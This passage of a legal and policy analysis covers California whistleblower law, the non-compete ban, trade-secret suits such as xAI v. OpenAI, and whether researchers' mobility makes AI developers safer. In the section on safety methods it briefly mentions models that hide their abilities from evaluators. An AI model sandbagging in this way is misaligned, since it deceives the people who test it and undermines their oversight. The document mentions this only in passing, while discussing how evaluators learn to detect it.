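The arbitrator must apply section 1102.5 or section 1107.1, including the rules on who must prove what. But the private hearing spares the developer much of the public exposure of a lawsuit, and courts rarely correct an arbitrator's mistakes. In *Saberin*, an employee in California had given "input" into the dismissal. Fliegel and Simons, in *California Court Answers the Question*, point out that the appeal court deferred to the arbitrator's finding that this input was not substantive. For a researcher in another state, a finding about who made the dismissal decision could settle the case.

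Arbitration may also make it harder to get an injunction quickly. While an arbitration is pending, a California court can normally issue a temporary order only if the arbitrator's award might otherwise come too late to help. It is unclear how that rule fits with the more generous standard in section 1107.1.

An arbitration clause does not stop an employee from reporting to the Attorney General, who can sue the developer over the violation she reports. The Labor Commissioner, who brought the *Kolla's* case, did not sign the clause either, so the Commissioner should be able to pursue the retaliation in court. Section 925 covers arbitration as well as lawsuits, so an employee in San Francisco can use it to void a clause that requires her to arbitrate in Texas, but not one that requires her to arbitrate in San Francisco.

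### The same researcher in four places

Suppose Ruth learns that her employer, a large frontier developer, has published false results for its biological tests. She tells California's Attorney General, and the company fires her for it. She has reported a violation of SB 53, so both statutes would protect her if California law applies.

If Ruth works in the San Francisco office, California law almost certainly protects her. The same would be true if she lived in Nevada and flew in every week, but she could not then use section 925, which applies only to employees who both live and work in California.

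If Ruth works in the Seattle office and a manager there decides to fire her, California law almost certainly does not protect her, even though the company has its headquarters in San Francisco. Advocate Magazine's *Golden State boundaries* quotes a federal court that found "no hint" that California's wage laws could apply to people who work exclusively in other states. If executives in San Francisco made the decision, Ruth could rely on the reasoning in *Saberin*, but she would probably still lose. She might have a claim under Washington law, because courts there, like California's, may forbid a dismissal that violates public policy, though LawAI notes that this protection varies widely by state.

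If Ruth works in London for a British subsidiary, under an English contract, she is in much the same position as Daramola and very probably has no claim in California. A decision by executives in San Francisco would give her an argument, but a court would be wary of applying the state's employment law in another country. She would instead rely on British law, where the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report dangers to health and safety or breaches of law. The Act sets stricter conditions for reports to outsiders who are not on an official list of British regulators and other bodies, which does not include California's Attorney General.

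The hardest case is Ruth working from home in Austin, Texas, for a team and a manager in San Francisco. Under the payslip test in *Ward*, California law does not cover her, because her principal place of work is Texas. Bloomberg Law's *California’s Noncompete Ban Getting Sidestepped in Court Rulings* reports that a federal court also refused to apply California's non-compete law to a remote worker in Nevada, even though his employer's website listed him as based in California. Under the reasoning in *Saberin*, however, California law could protect Ruth if her manager was in San Francisco when he decided to fire her. That approach suits retaliation claims better, because the wrong is the employer's decision. She might have an even chance of protection under California law, and a much lower one if the manager made the decision outside the state. Texas law would offer her little, since the Texas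 Supreme Court has declined to create a general claim for private whistleblowers.

Ruth would be much better protected if she worked from home in Oakland for a Texas developer, because she would be doing the work in California. She could probably also sue there. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that a federal court in California let a remote worker's retaliation claim against a Pennsylvania company proceed because the company had knowingly employed the worker in California.

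### What share of researchers California could protect

LawAI writes that most of the employees working on the frontier models likely to create the most worrying risks are in California, but gives no figures. The best public count is for Anthropic, which had a little over half its staff in the San Francisco area in January 2026. If its researchers were spread like its other staff, California law could protect about half of them. The share might be higher if the other offices have more sales staff, or lower by now because Anthropic has been hiring quickly in New York and London.

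Revelio Labs estimates that 56% of Google DeepMind's staff are in North America, which is only an upper limit for California because it includes Canada and the other 49 states. OpenAI's London headcount is public, but California's share can't be calculated without a figure for the state. There seems to be no public count of xAI's or Meta's AI researchers by state. The Chinese developers presumably do most of their research in China. California could therefore probably protect most researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, but there is no basis for saying the same of frontier researchers worldwide.

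Even a full count of researchers by office might not show who works from home in Texas. It also could not show how many of the researchers are covered employees under SB 53, or where managers are when they decide to fire someone, which may matter a great deal after *Saberin*.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

Headcounts may also leave out contractors who work alongside a developer's employees. According to the Institute for Law & AI, frontier developers commonly hire contractors for long engagements, and even for management. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's coverage before it passed, so a contractor in San Francisco has to argue that she is an employee to be protected.

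Section 2775 of the Labor Code makes that argument easier. It treats a worker as an employee unless the company proves that it does not control how she works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that she has an independent business of the same kind. A developer would struggle to show that testing models is outside its usual business. But the law applies a looser test to some professional services and some contracts between businesses, so a freelance tester like Diego cannot count on the stricter one.

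Some people who evaluate a developer's models are employed by an independent organisation, not by the developer. If one of them works in California and reports that the developer lied about its tests, section 1102.5 forbids her employer from punishing her. The section applies even if her employer is not the one breaking the law.

The developer can still end the evaluator's contract or cut off its access to the models. The Institute points out that evaluation providers have no protection from such retaliation, even when they take part in a government investigation. An evaluator that depends on a few developers for work therefore has a reason to keep its staff quiet. The evaluator may even fire an employee who reports a danger that involves no violation of law, because section 1107.1 applies only to frontier developers.

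## The ban on non-compete agreements and what employers use instead

An employee can still resign even if no whistleblower law protects them. If Omar, the app engineer who saw the virus results, leaves his San Francisco employer on Friday, he can start at a rival developer on Monday, because almost all non-compete agreements are unenforceable in California. His old employer can still make leaving expensive, and it can sue him if he takes its trade secrets.

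### A rule from 1872

The ban is in section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code, which voids any contract to the extent that it restrains someone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind", with a few exceptions (California Legislature, 2024). California originally followed the common law, which allowed such restraints if they were reasonable (Kachmar, 2008), but the legislature abandoned that approach in 1872.

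Employers kept arguing that a narrow enough restraint was valid, but the Supreme Court of California rejected that argument in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008). Raymond Edwards was a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in Los Angeles. His contract barred him for 18 months after leaving from doing the same kind of work for clients he had recently served, though he could do it for anyone else. In 2002, while Andersen was under indictment over Enron, the bank HSBC agreed to buy part of its tax practice and offered Edwards a job. Andersen would release him from the non-compete only if he gave up all legal claims against the firm. He refused, Andersen fired him, and HSBC withdrew its offer.

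The trial court upheld the agreement because it left Edwards free to practise his profession. The California Supreme Court held that it was void, since section 16600 makes no exception for narrow restraints. An AI developer in California therefore cannot make a non-compete enforceable by narrowing it, even to a three-month promise not to train language models at one named rival.

The main exception is for people who sell a business. Section 16601 (California Legislature, *2005 California Business and Professions Code Sections 16600-16607*, 2005) covers an owner who sells the goodwill of a business or all of her shares in one. For example, a researcher who founds a start-up and sells it to OpenAI can validly promise not to compete with the business she sold. Similar exceptions apply when people leave a partnership or a limited liability company. Most AI researchers own some shares in their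 employer, but that does not let the employer use the exception freely. In *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984), a California appeal court refused to enforce a non-compete against a doctor whose employer had made him buy shares to get around the ban.

### The laws of 2024

Even a void clause can keep an employee in her job if she thinks it is valid. An April 2023 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023) cited research showing that California employers still had staff sign clauses that were plainly unenforceable. It also stated that employers in other states were trying to stop California companies from hiring their former staff. Two laws that took effect in January 2024 address these problems.

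The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1076* (2023) added section 16600.1, which makes it unlawful to include a void non-compete in an employment contract. Employers had until February 14, 2024, to write individually to every employee with such a clause, including former employees who had worked for them after January 1, 2022, to say that it was void. Baker McKenzie's *Don't miss California's new noncompete notice requirement* (2024) advised companies to also check their equity award agreements, which grant employees shares and may contain non-competes. Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation, according to Vaquill's *California Non-Compete Section 16600* (2026).

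The bill also made clear that section 16600 applies to contracts the restrained person never signed, so two developers could not easily replace non-competes with a private agreement not to hire each other's researchers.

Senate Bill 699 added the second law, California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*. It makes a void non-compete unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". An employer may not try to enforce one, even if the employee worked outside California. An employee can sue for damages and an injunction, and an employer that loses must pay her reasonable legal fees. The bill's April draft would also have let the Attorney General sue under this section, but the final text mentions only employees.

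### When another state's court decides first

California can declare a non-compete void everywhere, but courts in other states decide whether to apply California law. In 2024, Michael Hermalyn left DraftKings, a sports betting company based in Massachusetts, for a job in Los Angeles with a subsidiary of a rival, Fanatics. He lived in New Jersey and was under a one-year non-compete that specified Massachusetts law. DraftKings sued in Massachusetts, and a federal judge barred him from competing anywhere in the United States for a year.

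The US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the order in *DraftKings Inc. v. Hermalyn* (2024). Massachusetts courts normally apply the law named in a contract. To override that choice, Hermalyn had to show, among other things, that California had a "materially greater interest" in the dispute than Massachusetts. He had done none of his work for DraftKings in California, and any harm to the company would occur in Massachusetts. Massachusetts legislators had also considered a California-style ban in 2009, but in 2018 they passed a compromise that allows non-competes for senior staff and normally limits them to a year. The court noted that the committee behind California's new laws had conceded that California could not dictate to courts elsewhere.

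Hermalyn asked the court to at least let him work in California. It refused, because online sports betting is illegal there and he would have been serving customers in other states from Los Angeles. A court might well refuse an AI researcher who moved from Boston to San Francisco too, since people everywhere would use the model she helped train.

The result would probably be different for someone who already worked in California. The First Circuit distinguished a 2018 Massachusetts case in which the employee had lived and worked in California both before and after he changed jobs. The Massachusetts court had applied California law to him even though his contract specified Massachusetts law.

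Later decisions have been more favourable to employees. In May 2025 Bloomberg Law published a survey of courts that had declined to apply California's ban, written by lawyers at the firm that had represented DraftKings. It included a federal court in Georgia that had rejected a claim by Lisa Carrandi, who had signed a non-compete in Georgia, moved to California while working for the same company, and then joined a competitor. Three months later, a federal appeals court revived her claim. Foley & Lardner's *Did the Eleventh Circuit Just Open the Door to Potential Extraterritorial Application* explains that her contract applied Georgia law only to disputes about the agreement itself, whereas her claim rested on section 16600.5. The appeals court left the lower court to decide whether Californian law applied.

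A North Carolina court went further in June 2026. The biotechnology company BioSkryb removed one of its co-founders, Jason West, in 2024, and he soon formed a new company. BioSkryb suspected that he had used its trade secrets to compete with it, and sued, partly to enforce his promises not to solicit its staff and customers. Both sides agreed that these promises were void if California law applied. Trading Secrets' *Liability Knows No Borders* (2026) reports that the contracts chose California law and that West had travelled to California for work at least 25 times. The court applied California law and held BioSkryb liable for trying to enforce the promises. It left damages and legal fees for later, according to HRD's *Biotech employer learns California law follows the contract across state lines* (2026).

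Pejman Saberin, the fired worker in Utah, also had a contract that chose Californian law, but he lost because the arrest-record laws he relied on do not mention work outside the state. Section 16600.5 does mention it. The legislature could have put similar words in its whistleblower laws, but did not. A San Francisco developer that uses Californian contracts for its New York staff may therefore have given up its power to stop them joining a rival, without giving them California's protection against retaliation.

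Courts still disagree about how far section 16600.5 reaches. Fisher Phillips' *One Year of California's New Non-Compete Law* quotes a federal court that thought the section applied only to employers based in California, and BioSkryb was not based there.

Judges in California are much more willing to apply the ban. In February 2026 a federal court there refused to enforce a former chief executive's non-compete even though the contract specified Delaware law, Bloomberg Law reported. In August a state appeal court refused to enforce a non-compete in a franchise agreement that specified New Jersey law, according to Lathrop GPM's *California Court of Appeal Holds Post-Term Noncompete Unenforceable Under California Law*. The outcome can therefore depend on which side sues first, and where. An employee who already lives and works in California may also be able to use section 925 to keep the case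 in the state.

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule banning nearly all non-competes nationwide, which would have prevented most of these disputes. A federal court in Texas blocked the rule on August 20, about two weeks before it was due to take effect, holding that the Commission had no power to make it. The Commission dropped its appeal in September 2025.

### Google DeepMind's researchers in London

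English courts enforce a non-compete if it is a reasonable way to protect the employer's business. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* describes 2025 reports that Google DeepMind was using such clauses to keep staff, especially those working on its Gemini models, from joining rivals for months after they quit. Some senior researchers faced a full year of *garden leave*, when an employee is paid but may not work for anyone else. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, said publicly that people there were contacting him in despair about how to get out of these terms.

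A researcher who spends a year at home returns to models she has never worked on, and a rival may prefer to hire someone who can start at once. She is still paid during that year, however, whereas many American non-competes provide no pay.

Suppose a DeepMind researcher in London accepts a job at Anthropic in San Francisco. A California court should treat her non-compete as void, but DeepMind could ask an English court to stop her from starting, and that court would have little reason to apply section 16600.5. A colleague with the same skills in Google's California offices could start at Anthropic the next day. Garden leave would not delay him either, because an at-will employee can normally resign without notice.

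The contrast gives American developers a reason unrelated to whistleblowers to expand in London, and it gives researchers a reason to prefer California. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November that DeepMind's London contracts also cause resentment because they restrict what people can say.

### Pay that depends on staying

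A California employer can still pay people to stay. AI developers usually give researchers part of their pay in shares that *vest*, or become the employee's property, over several years. Suppose Ruth receives $8 million in shares that vest in equal parts over four years. If she resigns after one year, she keeps $2 million and loses the other $6 million.

California law generally lets a company cancel an employee's unvested shares when the employee resigns, as the state's Supreme Court held in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009). But an employer may not make the loss depend on where the employee goes next. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), the same court refused to let a company stop a retired employee's pension because he had joined a competitor. Ruth's employer can therefore have a rule that cancels her unvested shares if she resigns for any reason, but not one that cancels them only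 if she joins OpenAI.

Unvested shares may do little to stop Ruth from joining a rich rival, which can offer her $6 million of its own, but a university, a small safety group or a state agency cannot offer that much. This kind of pay therefore does more to discourage researchers from joining organizations that might check on developers than from joining other developers. It also gives Ruth a reason to avoid dismissal, and so perhaps to keep quiet. Vested shares should not have this effect because she already owns them, although OpenAI threatened some departing employees' vested equity in 2024.

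Retention bonuses work in a similar way, but Section 16608, which applies to contracts made since January 2026, restricts terms that require an employee to repay money if she leaves. A developer can still reclaim part of a signing bonus, but only if it puts the repayment terms in a separate agreement, gives her time to consult a lawyer, and reduces the amount she owes in proportion to the time she has worked, reaching zero within two years. It can avoid these conditions by paying the bonus at the end of the two years instead.

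### Secrets in an employee's head

Employers may also require employees to keep information confidential. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, says California often enforces non-disclosure agreements if they cover little more than trade secrets. An agreement that covers too much can amount to a non-compete. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeal court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they would have kept a securities trader from working in his field at all. An AI developer that called everything an engineer had learned about training models confidential would risk the same ruling.

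A researcher who has spent a year learning which training methods fail will avoid them at her next job, even if she takes no files. In some states, her old employer could rely on the doctrine of *inevitable disclosure*, under which a court may bar someone from a job she could not do without using the old employer's secrets. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court applying Illinois law upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager from starting work at Quaker, a rival in sports drinks, for several months.

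California rejected this doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Douglas Whyte, a vice president at the lock maker Schlage, handled sales to Home Depot before leaving for Kwikset, which competed with Schlage for shelf space there. Schlage argued that he would inevitably use what he knew about its prices and plans. The appeal court reasoned that the doctrine would impose a non-compete on Whyte after he had left, without his agreement. It would make little sense for California to do that when it would not enforce a non-compete he had signed.

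An employer in California therefore has to prove that a former employee took or used a trade secret, or threatens to. The employer can't easily avoid *Whyte* by suing under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, because that law doesn't let a court block someone from taking a job. A court can put conditions on the job, but only based on evidence of threatened misuse, not just on what the person knows. This rule hurts developers, because a rival may benefit from a former employee's knowledge even when nobody can prove the rival used it.

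### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on September 24, 2025, accusing it of stealing trade secrets by hiring xAI's staff. The case originally involved eight former employees (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026), and the alleged secrets included source code (Claims Journal, *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI responded that xAI was relying on the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, according to OpenAI's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025).

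Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on February 24, 2026, because xAI had not connected OpenAI itself to anything the employees might have taken, but she gave xAI until March 17 to try again (Tishler, *xAI v. OpenAI*, 2026). xAI then asked for a six-month pause to look for evidence. Lin refused on the grounds that a company should investigate before it sues (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

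The new complaint focused on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who had worked on reinforcement learning for xAI's Grok 4. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good answers.) While Li still worked at xAI, OpenAI recruited him and asked him to give a presentation about a past project. His slides allegedly covered xAI's training recipes and which had worked best, and the first page was marked "confidential material". An xAI engineer had confirmed that the slides contained trade secrets.

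Lin dismissed this version on June 15, 2026, without allowing another. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* treats the request for a presentation as a routine part of hiring. If asking a candidate about past work counted as encouraging theft, almost any employer could face a lawsuit.

xAI also had not shown that OpenAI's interviewers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing trade secrets. It had not given the court the slides or alleged that Li displayed them. The word "confidential" might have referred to Li's promise to OpenAI to keep the recruitment private. Lin contrasted this with an earlier case in which a document had the name of the biotechnology company Genentech beside the word "confidential", and the recipient had been told not to show it to others. In a separate case, Li had invoked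 his constitutional right not to incriminate himself when asked whether he had shared secrets with OpenAI. Lin held that even if he had shared them, this would not show what OpenAI knew.

Lin's second reason may matter more for future cases. Under the federal statute, a company misappropriates a secret if it acquires, discloses or uses it, and Lin held that merely hearing a secret is not acquiring it. A company would not be liable if its interviewers listened to a candidate and did nothing with what they learned, even if they knew it was secret.

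The ruling makes it fairly safe to hire a rival's engineer and ask detailed questions about her work, but not to ask for the rival's documents, keep a file plainly marked as the rival's, or use a method the company knows is stolen. Lin decided only that xAI's allegations against OpenAI were too weak to proceed. She did not find that Li had kept xAI's secrets, and other judges do not have to follow her ruling. xAI does not appear to have appealed.

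A better complaint might still have failed later. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* raises the question of how xAI could have proved that a particular stolen file or method shaped anything in an OpenAI model. A model's weights do not record which training recipe produced them, so xAI would probably have needed evidence from OpenAI's internal documents or staff. Courts usually order a company to hand over such documents only after the case has survived a motion to dismiss.

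Despite these obstacles, other AI companies were turning to trade-secret suits against competitors and former employees, Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reported in October 2026. Lawyers attributed this to fierce competition for engineers and the shortage of other legal protection for AI technology. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) says that California's tighter limits on employment contracts could lead to more suits, but that the size of any effect is not yet known.

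A developer can also sue the engineer alone, as xAI did with Li. It then doesn't have to prove what the rival knew, and the engineer may have to pay for her own lawyers. OpenAI accused xAI of trying to "bully" its former employees. Whether or not that was fair, even an engineer who has taken nothing may hesitate to leave if she expects her employer to sue.

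## Whether the freedom to change employers makes developers safer

Even with the threat of a trade-secret lawsuit, a researcher in San Francisco can usually join a rival sooner than one in London or Boston. This could make developers safer, because employees who can easily leave are harder to ignore. It could also make them less safe, because powerful methods could spread quickly and the employees most worried about safety could leave the companies that most need them.

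### How an outside offer protects a worried researcher

Ruth's manager asks her to approve a model after four days of biological tests, though the company's safety framework promises three weeks. If she refuses, she might lose her job. In a state that enforces non-competes, she might then spend a year outside her field. If that year would cost her $2 million and she puts the chance of dismissal at one in five, refusing has an expected cost of $400,000. In California she could start at a rival within a month, which lowers the expected cost to about $33,000, provided the rival makes up for the unvested shares she would lose.

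Her manager has a reason to allow the three weeks even if he thinks she is wrong. If he overrules her, he may lose an evaluator who is hard to replace, and a competitor may gain one. This incentive doesn't require a regulator or a court, so it could help people whom whistleblower law leaves out, such as Omar. It could also make whistleblower law more useful, because an employee with another job offer doesn't have to rely on winning a retaliation case for income.

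Balan (2021), an economist at the Federal Trade Commission writing in a personal capacity, argues that non-competes may make it harder to escape an exploitative or abusive employer, a harm that conventional economic research does not measure. An abused employee benefits as soon as she leaves, but if Ruth leaves over a skipped test, the public benefits only if her departure, or the fear of it, gets the test done.

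Her manager might instead offer her a raise, or have a colleague who asks fewer questions give the approval. A rival might not want someone who left after a quarrel about safety, or might skip the same tests. The freedom to move probably helps most when at least one other developer is more careful than her current employer.

### Why free movement could make things worse

Much of what a researcher knows about training models is hard to write down. *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (Gilson, 1999) calls this kind of skill, which people acquire through experience, *tacit knowledge* and argues that it passes between companies most effectively when someone changes jobs.

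The freedom to change employers makes it hard for any developer to stay far ahead, which matters because a lead gives a company time to be careful. A developer three months ahead can spend an extra month on tests and still release first, but one only a week ahead would fall behind.

Free movement also helps new competitors. Marx and Fleming point out in *Non-compete Agreements* that start-ups have to recruit most of their skilled staff from existing companies, and conclude that non-competes generally favour established firms. Each new frontier developer is another company that might release a dangerous model.

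There is good evidence that non-competes slow innovation. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, studied changes in state law and found that stricter enforcement led to fewer patents, less movement of inventors and fewer new businesses, even though companies invested more in research. According to ProMarket, Kate Reinmuth and Emma Rockall also found less innovation where non-competes became stronger, especially in young, fast-growing sectors. Economists usually treat such results as a reason to ban non-competes, but someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast for safety research to keep up might treat them as a reason to allow non-competes.

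However, researchers who change employers also take safety methods with them. An evaluator who has learned to detect when a model hides its abilities can teach that method to a new employer. Nobody seems to have measured whether job changes spread safety methods as fast as they spread ways to make models more capable.

Departures can also leave a company with fewer internal critics. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, and that they are also the ones who would have complained. If four of a developer's ten evaluators think its tests are too short and all four resign, the remaining six may approve the next model without an argument. The Attorney General would also have four fewer likely witnesses to what the developer does after they leave.

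Hirschman thought that the possibility of leaving could also make complaints more effective. Ruth has the most influence over her employer while she might still leave, and she loses most of it once she does.

### What the labour-market studies measured

Gilson compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district outside Boston. Both grew up around leading universities, but Silicon Valley thrived while Route 128 declined. The scholar AnnaLee Saxenian had attributed the difference to a culture in which Californian engineers moved freely between firms, while New Englanders expected long careers at one. Gilson argued that the law had helped create those cultures, because Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not.

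Staff turnover at Silicon Valley's electronics firms averaged more than 35% a year in the 1970s. Gilson cites a study in which semiconductor engineers with patents changed jobs eight times as often within Silicon Valley as around Route 128. But comparing two regions cannot separate the effect of one law from the effects of their other differences.

*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) used monthly data from a national household survey to compare job changes in the 20 largest metropolitan areas. College-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates in California's other computer clusters were similar to Silicon Valley's, which suggests a statewide cause, such as California's ban on non-competes. However, the ban covers every industry, and outside computing Californians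 did not change jobs more often than other Americans. Fallick and colleagues cautioned that they had no direct evidence that the ban was responsible.

Michigan provided a better test when it accidentally repealed its ban on non-competes. The ban dated from 1905, and a general reform of the state's antitrust law repealed it in March 1985. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis did not mention non-competes, and a lawyer active at the time recalled, "We backed our way into it." In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (2008), a draft of a study published in 2009, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to follow 98,468 inventors in Michigan and in ten states that still did not enforce non-competes. They compared the change in how often inventors switched jobs in Michigan with the change in the other states, to account for any nationwide trend.

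Marx's *Employee Non-compete Agreements* reports the published finding that movement between employers among Michigan's inventors fell by about 8% relative to the other states, and by roughly twice as much among those with specialised skills or skills tied to one firm. The estimate is imprecise because a move appears in patent records only when an inventor patents again for a new employer, and the records do not show whether she resigned or lost her job.

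The result for specialists is probably the most relevant to AI. A general programmer can obey a non-compete by taking a job in another industry. The 2008 draft contrasts this programmer with a speech recognition scientist, whose skills are mainly useful to her employer's competitors. Someone who trains frontier models is in a position like the scientist's, so California's ban on non-competes may give her more freedom than it gives the average worker.

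Hawaii made the opposite change to Michigan's in July 2015, when it banned non-competes in new contracts at technology businesses only. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared the state's technology workers with workers in its other industries and with technology workers in other states, using data from 2013 to early 2017. The ban increased the rate at which technology workers left their employers by about 11%. Monthly pay for new hires rose by about 4%, while average pay for all technology workers rose by only 0.7%, probably because employers rarely renegotiate with existing employees.

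Hawaii is one small state, and its figure for departures includes dismissals, so Balasubramanian and colleagues also studied employment records from 30 states between 1991 and 2008. Technology workers who started a job in a state with average enforcement of non-competes had, eight years later, held about 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers in a state that did not enforce them. This fits the view that non-competes weaken employees' bargaining power.

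The evidence on pay is less clear for highly paid workers. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with non-competes earned more in states that enforced them vigorously, and conflicting studies of chief executives. An AI researcher with several offers and her own lawyer may be more like a chief executive than an average programmer. Where non-competes are enforceable, she could demand extra pay for signing one. California doesn't enforce them, so she might earn less there but remain free to leave.

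These studies suggest that people probably change jobs more often, and usually earn more, when non-competes are unenforceable. None of them measured safety, either by counting accidents or by recording how often employees refused work they thought was dangerous. They also don't show whether AI researchers would use their stronger position to ask for longer tests. The best evidence on that is what AI researchers have done.

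### The researchers who left to found Anthropic

In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about how to develop AI safely. They included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and several developers of GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model. Most worked in San Francisco, so OpenAI could not have enforced a non-compete against them.

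Their departure gave worried researchers at other companies somewhere else to work. It may also have influenced those companies' policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework, in September 2023. OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But Anthropic's example was not the only influence, because the British government had also asked developers to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023.

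The founders also took years of experience training large models to a new competitor. Anthropic seems to have recognised the danger of a race. It explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but chose to use it for safety research before releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Claude now competes with OpenAI's best models, so an OpenAI manager who wants another month of tests has to consider a rival that former colleagues built.

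OpenAI lost people who might have argued for more caution from inside. No one can know whether they would have won. The case shows that free movement can produce a developer with a stronger public commitment to safety, but it doesn't settle whether the industry as a whole became safer.

### The threat to move to Microsoft

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, employees published a letter threatening to resign unless the remaining directors reinstated him and then stepped down. The employees said they might follow Altman to a new subsidiary of Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. By November 22, OpenAI had announced an agreement for Altman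 to return, with a mostly new board.

Few examples of workforce leverage are clearer. The threat was credible because the employees had somewhere to go and no enforceable non-competes to delay them. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and already had a licence to much of its technology, so trade secrets were less of an obstacle than they would have been at another company. Signing was also fairly safe, because OpenAI could have dismissed one employee for threatening to leave but not nearly all of them.

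The employees used this power to restore a chief executive and remove directors, not to demand longer tests or a slower release. Those directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity rather than to its investors. Many employees also had money at stake because they expected to sell shares in a planned deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. In the letter, the employees accused the board of undermining the mission, and many of them may have believed this.

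The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, which reported in March 2024 that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The staff therefore did not overturn a decision about safety, but they did show that a board with the legal power to remove a chief executive might be unable to use that power. A future board that wanted to stop a profitable release would have to consider whether the staff would leave.

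The argument that the freedom to change employers makes developers safer depends on employees being more cautious than the people in charge. This freedom gives cautious employees a way to slow a reckless manager, but it also makes a board easier to defeat when the board is more cautious than the staff. California's ban on non-competes strengthens employees in both cases.

### Who has been moving between developers

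People have continued to move between the leading developers. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse (Fortune, 2025). Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

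Figures from the data company Zeki, which Fortune published in August 2026, support the same conclusion. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one it lost, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta three.

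These numbers are consistent with researchers choosing the most safety-conscious employer, but they do not show why people moved. Anthropic was growing very fast, and a growing company will hire many people for each one who leaves, whatever its staff think of its safety work. Its shares may also have attracted people who had no strong view on safety. DeepMind's London non-competes evidently did not stop people leaving, but it is hard to tell how much they slowed departures without figures for each office.

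Individual moves do not all favour caution either. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes how Lilian Weng, who had earlier led OpenAI's safety systems team, left Thinking Machines, a start-up she co-founded. Days after she announced her departure, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. She might make that work safer, but she would also be helping a leading developer with one of its most consequential projects.

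Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. In July 2026, according to Axios, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic. In November, TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* reported that Anthropic had also lost three important staff from its coding product, Claude Code, in two weeks, including the product lead, Cat Wu, who joined OpenAI.

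Some employees try to change a developer without leaving it. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that elite researchers were leading a rebellion that was reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, the best-known researchers still had considerable influence over their employers, even as AI was doing a growing share of the research.

### What happens when AI does more of the research

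A threat to resign works only while the company needs the employee, and it works better if a rival wants to hire her. Automation could reduce both the company's need for her and rivals' interest in her. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

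OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

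These figures describe work, not pay or job offers, so their effect on bargaining power can only be inferred. If agents can run most of Ruth's tests, her manager loses less by ignoring her. Rivals with similar agents may also have less reason to hire her, which would make the freedom to join them worth less.

A mass threat to leave could also lose its force. If the 700 employees who threatened to leave OpenAI for Microsoft in 2023 had done so, very few people would have remained to continue its research. A developer with capable AI agents might keep working for months with a small loyal staff while it recruited replacements, because it would still have its agents, computers and model weights.

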